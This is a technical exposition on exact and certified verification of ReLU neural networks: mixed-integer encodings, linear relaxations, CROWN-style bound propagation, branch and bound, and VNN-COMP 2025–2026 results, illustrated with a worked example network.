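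Other methods compute bounds on the Lipschitz constant and can show when those bounds are exact. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and give a test that can confirm the bound is exact. These programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the researchers also construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) replaces the on/off conditions with quadratic constraints, derives lower and upper bounds, and gives conditions under which both equal the exact constant.

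## Encoding a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

Enumeration solves a separate problem for each linear piece. A mixed-integer program instead encodes the whole network as one optimisation problem, with a 0-1 variable for the state of each unit that could switch. LipMIP encodes the gradient this way. Finding the worst-case output change requires encoding only the network's forward computation, so the program is simpler than LipMIP's. A general-purpose solver searches the activation patterns and can often rule out many of them at once.

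### One binary variable per unstable unit

Suppose that the input z of a ReLU unit stays between l and u for every allowed perturbation. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and its output is y = z. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and y = 0. Both are linear equations. The unit is unstable only if l < 0 < u, and in that case Tjeng and colleagues add a binary variable a and replace y = max(0, z) with

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

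If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, this is possible only if z ≥ 0, and y ≤ u is redundant because z never exceeds u. If a = 0, the inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. Since y ≥ z, this is possible only if z ≤ 0, and y ≤ z − l is redundant because z is never below l. At z = 0 both values of a are allowed, and both give y = 0. Some papers, such as *FormuEvo*, use the opposite convention, in which the binary is 1 when the unit is off.

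The weighted sums, the biases and an ℓ∞ ball are already linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). This encoding is called the big-M formulation, after the large constants, here u and −l, that make an inequality have no effect for one value of the binary variable. The bounds must be valid, because a range that is too narrow would exclude inputs the network can receive. A range that is too wide still gives the right answer, but usually more slowly.

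In the example network with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, the input of unit 1 ranges from 0 to 1, that of unit 2 from −1.5 to 0.5 and that of unit 3 from −0.3 to 0.7. Unit 1 never switches off, so two binaries are enough. The program is to maximise

(x₁ + 0.5) + 3y₂ − y₃

with x₁ and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, a₂ and a₃ equal to 0 or 1, and

y₂ ≥ 0,  y₂ ≥ −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5,  y₂ ≤ 0.5a₂,  y₂ ≤ −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − a₂),

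y₃ ≥ 0,  y₃ ≥ x₂ + 0.2,  y₃ ≤ 0.7a₃,  y₃ ≤ x₂ + 0.2 + 0.3(1 − a₃).

The maximum is 1.0, for instance at (0.5, −0.2). The output at the origin is 0.3, so Δ(0.5) = 0.7.

Most other common layers fit the same framework. Tjeng and colleagues point out that convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, as is batch normalisation after training. A maximum of several values, as in max pooling, needs one binary variable per candidate. Exactly one binary equals 1, which selects its candidate. The result y must be at least as large as every candidate and no larger than the selected one. The same encoding can select the highest-scoring rival class, so a single program can cover all rivals. Before building the program, one can drop every class whose score has an upper bound below the lower bound of another class's score.

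### How the norms enter

For a fixed radius, the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls add the same linear inequalities as in the problem on a single piece. The ℓ2 ball adds the quadratic constraint Σδᵢ² ≤ ε², so the solver must handle mixed-integer programs with convex quadratic constraints.

To find the minimum adversarial distortion, one swaps the objective and the constraint, as on a single piece. For the ℓ∞ norm, the program minimises a new variable e subject to −e ≤ δᵢ ≤ e for every i. For the ℓ1 norm, it minimises the sum of the extra variables uᵢ that describe the ℓ1 ball. The ℓ2 norm needs no new variables. The program minimises Σδᵢ², and the distortion is the square root of the minimum, so the objective is quadratic but the constraints remain linear. None of the three norms requires extra binary variables.

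Minimising the distortion tends to be harder than checking a given radius, because the bounds l and u must hold over a region large enough to contain the unknown answer. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, found this form manageable only for their smaller digit classifiers. Any perturbation already known to reach the threshold helps, as it does in the walk from piece to piece, because the bounds then need to hold only in a ball whose radius is the size of that perturbation.

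### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to find l and u. The upper bound u is the weighted sum plus the bias, computed with every positively weighted input at its upper limit and every negatively weighted input at its lower limit. Swapping the limits gives l. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u), which bounds an input to the next layer.

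Interval bounds are exact in the first layer for an ℓ∞ ball, where they agree with the dual-norm formula. From the second layer on, they usually overestimate the range because they do not account for the dependence of a unit's inputs on the same x, as *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Tsay and colleagues add that the errors grow from layer to layer.

In the example, intervals give an upper bound of 1 + 3 · 0.5 − 0 = 2.5 on the output, but no single perturbation brings all three units to these extremes. The same was true of the earlier bound of 5.7 on the rise at ε = 1.

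A tighter bound comes from keeping the constraints of the MILP but letting each binary take any value from 0 to 1. The inequality y ≤ u·a then requires a ≥ y/u, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) requires a ≤ 1 − (y − z)/(−l). A suitable a exists exactly when the lower of these limits does not exceed the upper, which rearranges to

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this confines the point (z, y) to a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows the two lower sides. This is the triangle relaxation, which *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) calls the Planet relaxation. It has no binary variables, so for an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 ball the problem is a linear program. Every input–output pair of the real network still satisfies the constraints, so the program's maximum is a certified upper bound on the true maximum.

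For unit 2 of the example, the upper side of the triangle is y₂ ≤ 0.25z₂ + 0.375. The relaxed program has a maximum of 1.225, at (0.5, −0.2), which is much closer to the true maximum of 1.0 than the interval bound is. At this point unit 2 receives −1.2 and should output 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 0.075, with a₂ = 0.15. Multiplying this by the unit's output weight of 3 gives 0.225, the entire error.

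The solution also gives a lower bound, because the real network outputs 1.0 at (0.5, −0.2). One linear program therefore places the maximum between 1.0 and 1.225. The upper bound proves robustness for the threshold of 2, which the interval bound of 2.5 cannot do. Fixing the state of unit 2 closes the remaining gap.

The triangle is widest at z = 0, where it allows an output as high as −lu/(u − l) instead of 0. Narrower bounds make it thinner, but a larger ball does not always increase the error. At ε = 1, interval bounds give an upper limit of 6.0 on the example's output, while the relaxation gives the true maximum, 3.3. At the worst corner, (−1, 1), the inputs to units 1 and 2 are at endpoints of their ranges, where the triangle has no slack. Unit 3 has a negative output weight, so maximising the network's output pushes the unit's output down to its true value.

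### Tightening the bounds with linear programs

The relaxation can also provide the bounds for the exact program. For each unit in a deeper layer, one linear program maximises the unit's input and another minimises it, both subject to the relaxed constraints of the earlier layers. These bounds account for the dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores.

Suppose the example's output fed another ReLU unit, with input f(x) − 1.3. At ε = 0.5, interval bounds place f between −0.7 and 2.5, so the new unit's input could range from −2.0 to 1.2 and the unit would need a binary variable. Linear programming places f between −0.35 and 1.225, so the new unit's input is at most −0.075. The unit is therefore always off and needs no binary variable. Each binary variable removed halves the number of on/off combinations the solver may have to consider.

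Computing bounds by linear programming requires two linear programs per unit. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes this as scaling badly to deep and large networks. Tjeng and colleagues reduce the number of programs by progressive tightening. They compute interval bounds first and use linear programming only if these leave the unit's state undecided. They stop once they know the state, because more precise bounds would not improve the encoding. Tsay and colleagues allowed each linear program five seconds and used the interval bound if it did not finish. They note that one can solve all the programs for a layer in parallel.

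One can also keep the binary variables when bounding a unit, which gives the tightest possible bounds but can take exponential time in the deeper layers. Tjeng and colleagues observe that stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound, because the solver proves progressively tighter bounds as it runs.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) found, in a test on 1,080 trained networks, that tighter bounds from linear programming made solving considerably faster but did not substantially increase the number of problems solved within the time limit.

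### Reluplex and the first fast mixed-integer verifier

Before mixed-integer solvers became competitive on this problem, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly. It gives each unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and allows them to violate the ReLU constraint temporarily. It repairs violated constraints one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, splitting about 10% of the units often produced bounds tight enough to fix the states of all the rest. In a comparison on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, whereas the commercial solver Gurobi solved three and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Harder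 properties took Reluplex far longer. Proving one of them for 41 networks took about four and a half days in total and 1.5 million splits, and the solver timed out on four other networks.

Tjeng and colleagues also used Gurobi, but reported that their verifier found minimum ℓ∞ distortions for small digit classifiers 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from an earlier publication instead of running it themselves, so differences in hardware may account for part of the gap. The tasks also differed from the ACAS Xu queries. Still, a factor of 100 or more is hard to attribute to hardware alone, and their ablation test, which removed one feature of the verifier at a time, shows how much its speed depends on the encoding.

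The test used a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be robust, and allowed perturbations within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Times are means per image, and each search node is one linear program.

| Version of the verifier | Finding bounds | Solving | Total | Search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 3.5 s | 1.9 | 0 |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.7 s | 0.11 s | 7.8 s | 1.9 | 0 |
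| With bounds for all valid images, not just the ball | 1.5 s | 56 s | 58 s | 650 | 0.5% |
| With symmetric bounds, −M and M | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The time for bounds over all valid images excludes a one-off computation of about an hour. In the version with symmetric bounds, M is the larger of −l and u. Several earlier verifiers used this simplification, which nearly doubles the width of the range when a unit is off for most inputs and can only barely switch on.

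Both simplifications weaken the relaxation of the example at ε = 0.5. If unit 2 gets the bounds −1.5 and 1.5 instead of −1.5 and 0.5, the relaxed maximum rises from 1.225 to 2.3. If one computes the bounds over the whole square from −1 to 1 and imposes ε = 0.5 only afterwards, unit 1 also needs a binary variable. The relaxed maximum is then 3.05, which is worse than the plain interval bound.

With the complete verifier, the solver settled more than 95% of the test images without branching on any binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues could therefore determine the classifier's exact adversarial error, 4.38%, which includes some adversarial examples that PGD had missed. They describe this as the first exact adversarial error for an MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The exact distances on the small digit classifiers also showed that certificates could be loose, with the best certified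 ℓ∞ radius less than half the true minimum distortion.

### Unstable units and solving time

The number of unstable units predicts solving time better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues measured both for five digit classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. All five had been trained for robustness, either on PGD perturbations or by minimising a certified bound on the worst-case loss.

| Network | Robust training | ReLUs | Unstable units | Classes ruled out | Mean time |
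|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | certified bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200 units | PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 units | certified bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 546 unstable units took almost 40 times as long as the one with 121. The slowest network had only 500 ReLUs, about a hundredth as many as the large convolutional network. The slowest and the large convolutional network had similar numbers of unstable units, but for the slowest the bounds never ruled out a class in advance, so every incorrect class stayed in the program.

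The count does not fully predict solve time either. A residual network for the CIFAR-10 colour images had 107,496 ReLUs, of which 1,906 were unstable at a radius of 8/255, yet verification took only 15 seconds per image on average. That network misclassified 73% of the test images without any perturbation, which left relatively few to prove robust.

Low counts of unstable units may also depend on using the same radius as in training. For the small convolutional network trained with a certified bound at radius 0.1, the number of unstable units rose sharply once the radius exceeded 0.102. The other two networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested this way showed no such jump.

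Small weights can make a network harder to verify while contributing little to its accuracy. In the 500-unit network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%. The certified upper limit on the adversarial error dropped from 31% to 18%. Most of that drop came from settling more images, since the lower limit, based on adversarial examples found, rose slightly from 14.4% to 15.0%.

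An exact verifier can run out of time on images that an incomplete one certifies, as happened with 372 images on the original 500-unit network. Running time also depends on the solver. On the small convolutional network trained with a certified bound, replacing Gurobi with the open-source solver Cbc raised the mean time from 3.5 to 19 seconds. With GLPK, another open-source solver, the mean was 36 seconds and almost 4% of the images timed out.

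### Stronger formulations

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU if one knows only the range of its input z. But a unit in a network receives a weighted sum of several values, and the triangle ignores which combination of values produced z. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* with the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 0), the unit outputs 0, but the triangle allows an output of 0.25. The tightest convex relaxation over x₁ and x₂ allows only 0 there, because a corner is not a weighted average of other points in the square.

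Anderson and colleagues derive the tightest possible formulation for a single ReLU unit whose inputs each lie in a known range. It adds no variables to the big-M formulation, but its number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Adding them all is impractical, so the solver starts from the big-M formulation and adds only inequalities that the current relaxed solution violates, called cuts. Finding the most violated one takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

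For unit 2 of the example at ε = 0.5, the new inequalities are

y₂ ≤ 0.5 − x₁ − 0.5a₂  and  y₂ ≤ x₂ + 0.5 − 0.5a₂.

The old relaxed solution, x₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.15 and y₂ = 0.075, violates y₂ ≤ 0.5 − x₁ − 0.5a₂, because the right-hand side is −0.075 there. Adding both inequalities lowers the relaxed maximum from 1.225 to 1.15, which is still above 1.0 even though each unit's description is now as tight as possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that such a relaxation can mix activation patterns that are incompatible across the network.

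Giving each unit its own copy of its inputs produces equally tight relaxations, but the number of variables then grows quickly with layer width. Anderson and colleagues compared the alternatives on two MNIST classifiers with 692 ReLUs each, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They trained one in the standard way and the other with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The table gives average times over 100 problems, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per problem.

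| Formulation | Standard training | Training with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Copies of the inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |

For the network with standard training, the solver failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems with the ordinary big-M formulation. The penalty made verification easier partly because it let the bounds fix the states of 73% of the ReLUs, compared with 28% under standard training.

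Tsay and colleagues balance the size of the program against the tightness of its relaxation by dividing each unit's inputs into groups and adding one variable per group. A single group is equivalent to big-M, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation for the unit. In the example, where each unit has at most two inputs, going from one group to two would lower the bound from 1.225 to 1.15.

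On larger networks, using a few groups worked best. For an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, Tsay and colleagues computed the worst perturbation in an ℓ1 ball of radius 5 for 100 images. Within an hour per image, big-M solved 38 problems, two groups solved 59 and four groups solved 48. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, big-M solved 62 problems, two groups solved 69 and four groups solved 85. Using more groups tightens the relaxation but makes each linear program in the search larger. Grouping inputs with similar weights also solved more problems than grouping them at random.

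### Mixed-integer solvers in recent work

The big-M encoding is still used as a baseline. *DCEmbed* (2026), which optimises over networks that approximate models requiring more computation, compares against it both with and without linear-programming bounds. *FormuEvo* uses the minimum-distortion problem to test whether a language model can guide a search for formulations that can be solved faster.

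The full encoding, however, has become less common as a verifier's main method. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that with hundreds of unstable units, even Gurobi generally fails to produce accurate bounds from it. The paper therefore studies partial encodings, which keep binary variables for selected units and relax the others. A partial encoding still gives a valid upper bound, but that bound may exceed the true worst case. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, all the top-performing tools in recent editions of VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural network verifiers, are hybrids that no longer rely on a compact mixed-integer program alone.

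## Branch and bound, and the size of network it can handle

A mixed-integer solver uses branch and bound. It relaxes the binary variables to compute a bound, then fixes them one at a time. Specialised verifiers run the same search directly on the network's units, and instead of solving linear programs they compute bounds in large batches on a GPU. These verifiers can now answer some robustness questions about image classifiers with millions of parameters, although most verifiers still fail on some very small networks.

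### The search, step by step

The search stores the highest output it has found so far at any allowed input. An attack such as PGD usually provides the first value. The search then proceeds as follows.

1. Compute an upper bound on the output over the whole ball. If it equals the best output found, that output is the maximum.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit's input now has a known sign, so the exact equation y = z or y = 0 replaces the triangle relaxation.
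3. Compute an upper bound for each case, and update the best output if this turns up a better input.
4. Discard every case whose bound is no higher than the best output found.
5. Split the remaining cases in the same way, and stop when none remains.

In the example network at ε = 0.5, one FGSM step from the origin reaches (0.5, −0.5), where the output is 1.0. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.225, and the whole gap comes from unit 2, so unit 2 is the natural one to split. The bound becomes 1.0 with unit 2 off and 0.8 with it on. Neither bound exceeds the output already found, so a single split is enough to prove that the maximum is 1.0 and that Δ(0.5) = 0.7.

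When unit 2 is off, unit 3 is still unstable, so that case contains two linear pieces, but one bound covers both. Branch and bound saves work over enumeration because a single bound can rule out many pieces. With 40 unstable units there are up to a trillion on/off patterns, and discarding a case after ten splits removes about a billion of them. In the worst case, the search discards nothing early and has to split every unstable unit. Each remaining case is then a single linear piece, and a linear program finds the exact maximum on it. With exact arithmetic, the search therefore always ends.

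The choice of which unit to split first matters. Splitting unit 3 first achieves nothing if unit 2's input keeps its old range, from −1.5 to 0.5, because both bounds stay at 1.225. Recomputing the range in each case tightens it. When unit 3 is off, x₂ is at most −0.2, so unit 2's input is also at most −0.2 and the unit is always off. When unit 3 is on, the lower end of unit 2's range rises from −1.5 to −1.2. Both bounds then fall to 1.0, which ends the search.

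In a deep network, recomputing ranges after every split takes a lot of time. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, gained a faster method called Clip-and-Verify. It uses the split constraints to cut away parts of the input region and to tighten the ranges of units in the middle layers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' estimate that the method can reduce problem size and running time by more than half when proving that a network keeps a controlled system stable.

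### Bounding the output backwards

A long search must bound a very large number of cases, so each bound must be fast to compute. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the method that most leading verifiers now build on. CROWN encloses each unit's activation between two straight lines, then carries a linear bound from the output back to the input.

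For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the upper line is the top side of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, since all these lines lie on or below the ReLU. A stable unit needs no approximation.

Take a network with two hidden layers:

f(x) = c·a⁽²⁾ + d,  a⁽²⁾ = ReLU(W⁽²⁾a⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾),  a⁽¹⁾ = ReLU(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾).

To bound f from above, replace each unit i of the second layer with its upper line if cᵢ is positive and with its lower line if cᵢ is negative. Writing the chosen line as sᵢz + tᵢ gives

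f(x) ≤ Σ cᵢ(sᵢzᵢ⁽²⁾ + tᵢ) + d.

The inputs z⁽²⁾ are affine functions of a⁽¹⁾. Substituting them leaves a bound that is linear in the first layer:

f(x) ≤ v·a⁽¹⁾ + constant,  where vⱼ = Σ cᵢsᵢWᵢⱼ⁽²⁾.

Now treat the first layer the same way, choosing the upper line where vⱼ is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Substituting z⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾ gives a linear function of the input, f(x) ≤ w·x + k, and the dual-norm formula finds its maximum over the ball:

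w·x₀ + k + ε‖w‖∗.

Swapping the two lines at every step gives a lower bound on f. The weight vⱼ sums all the routes from first-layer unit j to the output before CROWN chooses a line, so opposing effects cancel, unlike in interval arithmetic. The lines for the second layer require ranges for that layer's inputs. CROWN finds these by running the same procedure with each unit's input in place of the network's output, so it processes the layers in order from first to last.

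In the example at ε = 0.5, unit 1 is always on. Unit 2 has a positive output weight and gets its upper line, 0.25z₂ + 0.375. Unit 3 has a negative output weight and gets its lower line, αz₃. The result is

f(x) ≤ 0.25x₁ + (0.75 − α)x₂ + 1.25 − 0.2α,

and the maximum of the right-hand side over the square is 1.375 + 0.5|0.75 − α| − 0.2α. With α = 0 the bound is 1.75, and with α = 1 it is 1.3. Both are well below the interval bound of 2.5.

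Fast-Lin, an earlier algorithm, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line. For unit 3 that slope is 0.7, which leads to a bound of 1.26. CROWN allows the two slopes to differ, and Zhang and colleagues report that its certified lower bounds on the minimum distortion are up to 26% higher than Fast-Lin's. They could certify an input to a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one CPU core. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid, because it needs only a line above the activation function and a line below it.

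### Slopes, multipliers and cuts

α-CROWN treats the lower slopes as variables and improves them by gradient steps. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without losing the guarantee. In the example the best slope is 0.75 and the bound is 1.225, exactly the value from linear programming. For one hidden layer the two always agree, because choosing the best slopes is the dual of the linear program, a second optimisation problem with the same optimal value. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can also tune the slopes behind the ranges of the middle layers, which an ordinary linear program takes as fixed.

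Branching creates a further difficulty. The last step of CROWN maximises a linear function over the whole ball and ignores the inequality that defines the case. Consider again the case in which unit 3 is off, with the old range for unit 2. Unit 3 now contributes nothing, so

f(x) ≤ 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 1.25.

Over the square, the right-hand side reaches 1.75 at (0.5, 0.5), where unit 3 would in fact be on. The bound is higher than it was before the split. β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for the split constraint x₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0. Wherever the constraint holds, −β(x₂ + 0.2) is zero or positive, so adding it keeps the upper bound valid:

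f(x) ≤ 0.25x₁ + (0.75 − β)x₂ + 1.25 − 0.2β.

With β = 0.75, the maximum over the square falls to 1.225. Each split has its own multiplier, and the verifier tunes all the slopes and multipliers together. Once it has split every unstable unit, the best multipliers give the exact maximum on the remaining linear piece. If a case is impossible, such as unit 2 on and unit 3 off, the multipliers can make the bound arbitrarily low, and the search discards the case.

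Even the best slopes and multipliers cannot make the bound tighter than the relaxation behind it. Cutting planes tighten the relaxation itself, and bound propagation can include them through further multipliers. The two cuts for unit 2 from the previous section, each added to y₂ ≤ 0.5a₂, imply

y₂ ≤ 0.25 − 0.5x₁  and  y₂ ≤ 0.25 + 0.5x₂.

Unit 2 has output weight 3. Using the first inequality twice and the second once, with a slope of 0.5 for unit 3, gives

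f(x) ≤ (x₁ + 0.5) + 2(0.25 − 0.5x₁) + (0.25 + 0.5x₂) − 0.5(x₂ + 0.2) = 1.15.

All the input terms cancel, and the result matches the linear program with the same cuts. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN has two components for cuts. GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes to the bound propagation, and BICCOS infers new ones from the search. For example, if the search has already discarded the case in which unit 4 is on and unit 9 is off, no better perturbation can have that combination. The inequality a₄ ≤ a₉ is therefore valid in every other case and may tighten the bounds there.

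### GPUs and mixed-integer solvers

Backward bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform quickly. The cases in a search share the same weights and differ only in their ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a verifier can stack many cases and bound them all in one pass. A simplex solver takes a long sequence of steps that depend on each other, which makes the work hard to spread over thousands of GPU cores. The verifier can also stop early, so it can give every case in the batch the same small number of gradient steps.

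Ten of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 ran on machines with a GPU. In both years, the organisers found that the best tools combined GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

Mixed-integer solvers are still useful when the network is small enough for each linear program to be fast. They include general-purpose cuts and search rules developed over decades, and may finish after few splits. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, but computes the ranges with α-CROWN instead of linear programming, which is slower. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, lets users pass selected cases of the search to a mixed-integer solver.

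### Splitting the input instead of the units

Branch and bound can also divide the input region, usually by cutting a box in half along one coordinate. In the example at ε = 0.5, cutting the square at x₁ = 0 works as well as splitting unit 2. In the right half, unit 2 is always off and the bound is 1.0. In the left half, its input ranges from −1 to 0.5, and the narrower triangle gives a bound of 0.8.

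Splitting the input works best when there are few inputs and many unstable units. A smaller input box narrows the ranges of all units in all layers, whereas splitting one unit settles only that unit directly. Halving every side of the box produces 32 boxes for five inputs but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image, and halving just one side hardly changes the ranges if each pixel has little influence. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, accordingly splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLU units for larger networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once.

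Agate, a new and unfinished tool in the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of how far input splitting can go with the simplest bounds. It combined input splitting with plain interval arithmetic and proved 254 properties, all on benchmarks with at most 100 inputs. It proved none on several other benchmarks with only two to six inputs, so having few inputs does not guarantee a proof when the bounds are weak.

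Splitting on ReLU units eventually ends because a network has finitely many of them, but input boxes can be halved forever. Smaller boxes bring the upper bound as close as desired to the true maximum, but the gap may never close completely. For smooth activations, which have no finite set of linear pieces, this limitation applies to splitting in general.

### What current verifiers can settle

Each VNN-COMP problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

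In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,575 instances solved, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. Vibecheck was a new tool that its two developers had built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The totals for the two years are not comparable, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24.

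The 2026 entries also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never branches. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if all three are inconclusive. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on eight benchmarks, using figures from Ladner and colleagues. The time limits are means per instance.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
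|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | about 27 s | 100% | 0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 76.2% |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 30 s | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 80.0% | 16.5% |
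| TinyImageNet residual network | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 61.5% | 0% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 1,200 s | 100% | 0% |

Branching and tighter relaxations matter mainly for proofs. Over the whole main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but SuperSimple proved only 544 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Some of that difference arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and some because the proposers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks removed images that plain CROWN could already certify. ACAS Xu had no such filter, and α,β-CROWN proved all 139 of its properties that hold, while SuperSimple proved 54.

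Verification on ACAS Xu has also become much faster since Reluplex, which needed days for one property. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN finished many of them in about two seconds, though on much newer hardware.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The controller benchmark has 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove any of its properties, which must hold across whole regions of the drone's possible states. The transformers are also tiny by current standards, and their proposers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them at all.

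On one transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result needs caution because the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a verifier that wrongly reports robustness. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, received credit for 204 such claims in 2026, although its developer describes them as unsound. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer that year, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers want to eventually require checkable proofs from verifiers.

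### Unsolved instances and exact maxima

Kaulen built a benchmark for the 2026 competition from six convolutional image classifiers that he had trained to be provably robust. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. He picked 60 instances for the benchmark, including 18 of the timeouts. In the competition, which allowed an average of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and no tool solved 21 of them.

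Kaulen deliberately chose hard instances there, so the verifier solves more than 63% of ordinary test images. But even a few timeouts leave the adversarial error uncertain. For the wider of his two CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, 14.3% of the runs timed out, so the adversarial error is between 25.4% and 39.7%. For the narrower network at 8/255, 1.3% timed out, and the error is between 63.2% and 64.5%.

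Binarised traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights or activations take only the values 1 and −1, were even harder to certify. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, but no tool proved any instance robust.

Each solved instance in these results establishes only whether the output can cross one threshold within one region, not the worst-case output change Δ(ε) or the minimum distortion ρ. Another perturbation may push the output much further past the threshold than the counterexample does, and a proof that no crossing is possible does not show how close the output can come.

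Computing the maximum usually takes more work than proving that the output stays below a threshold. In the example at ε = 0.5, the first bound of 1.225 proves that the output stays below 2, and one split proves that it stays below 1.1. Establishing the maximum of 1.0 requires closing the gap between the upper bound and the best output found. The same split does this in the example, but in a large network many cases may have bounds just above the best output found. Bisection has the same difficulty because its thresholds get closer to the true maximum as it proceeds.

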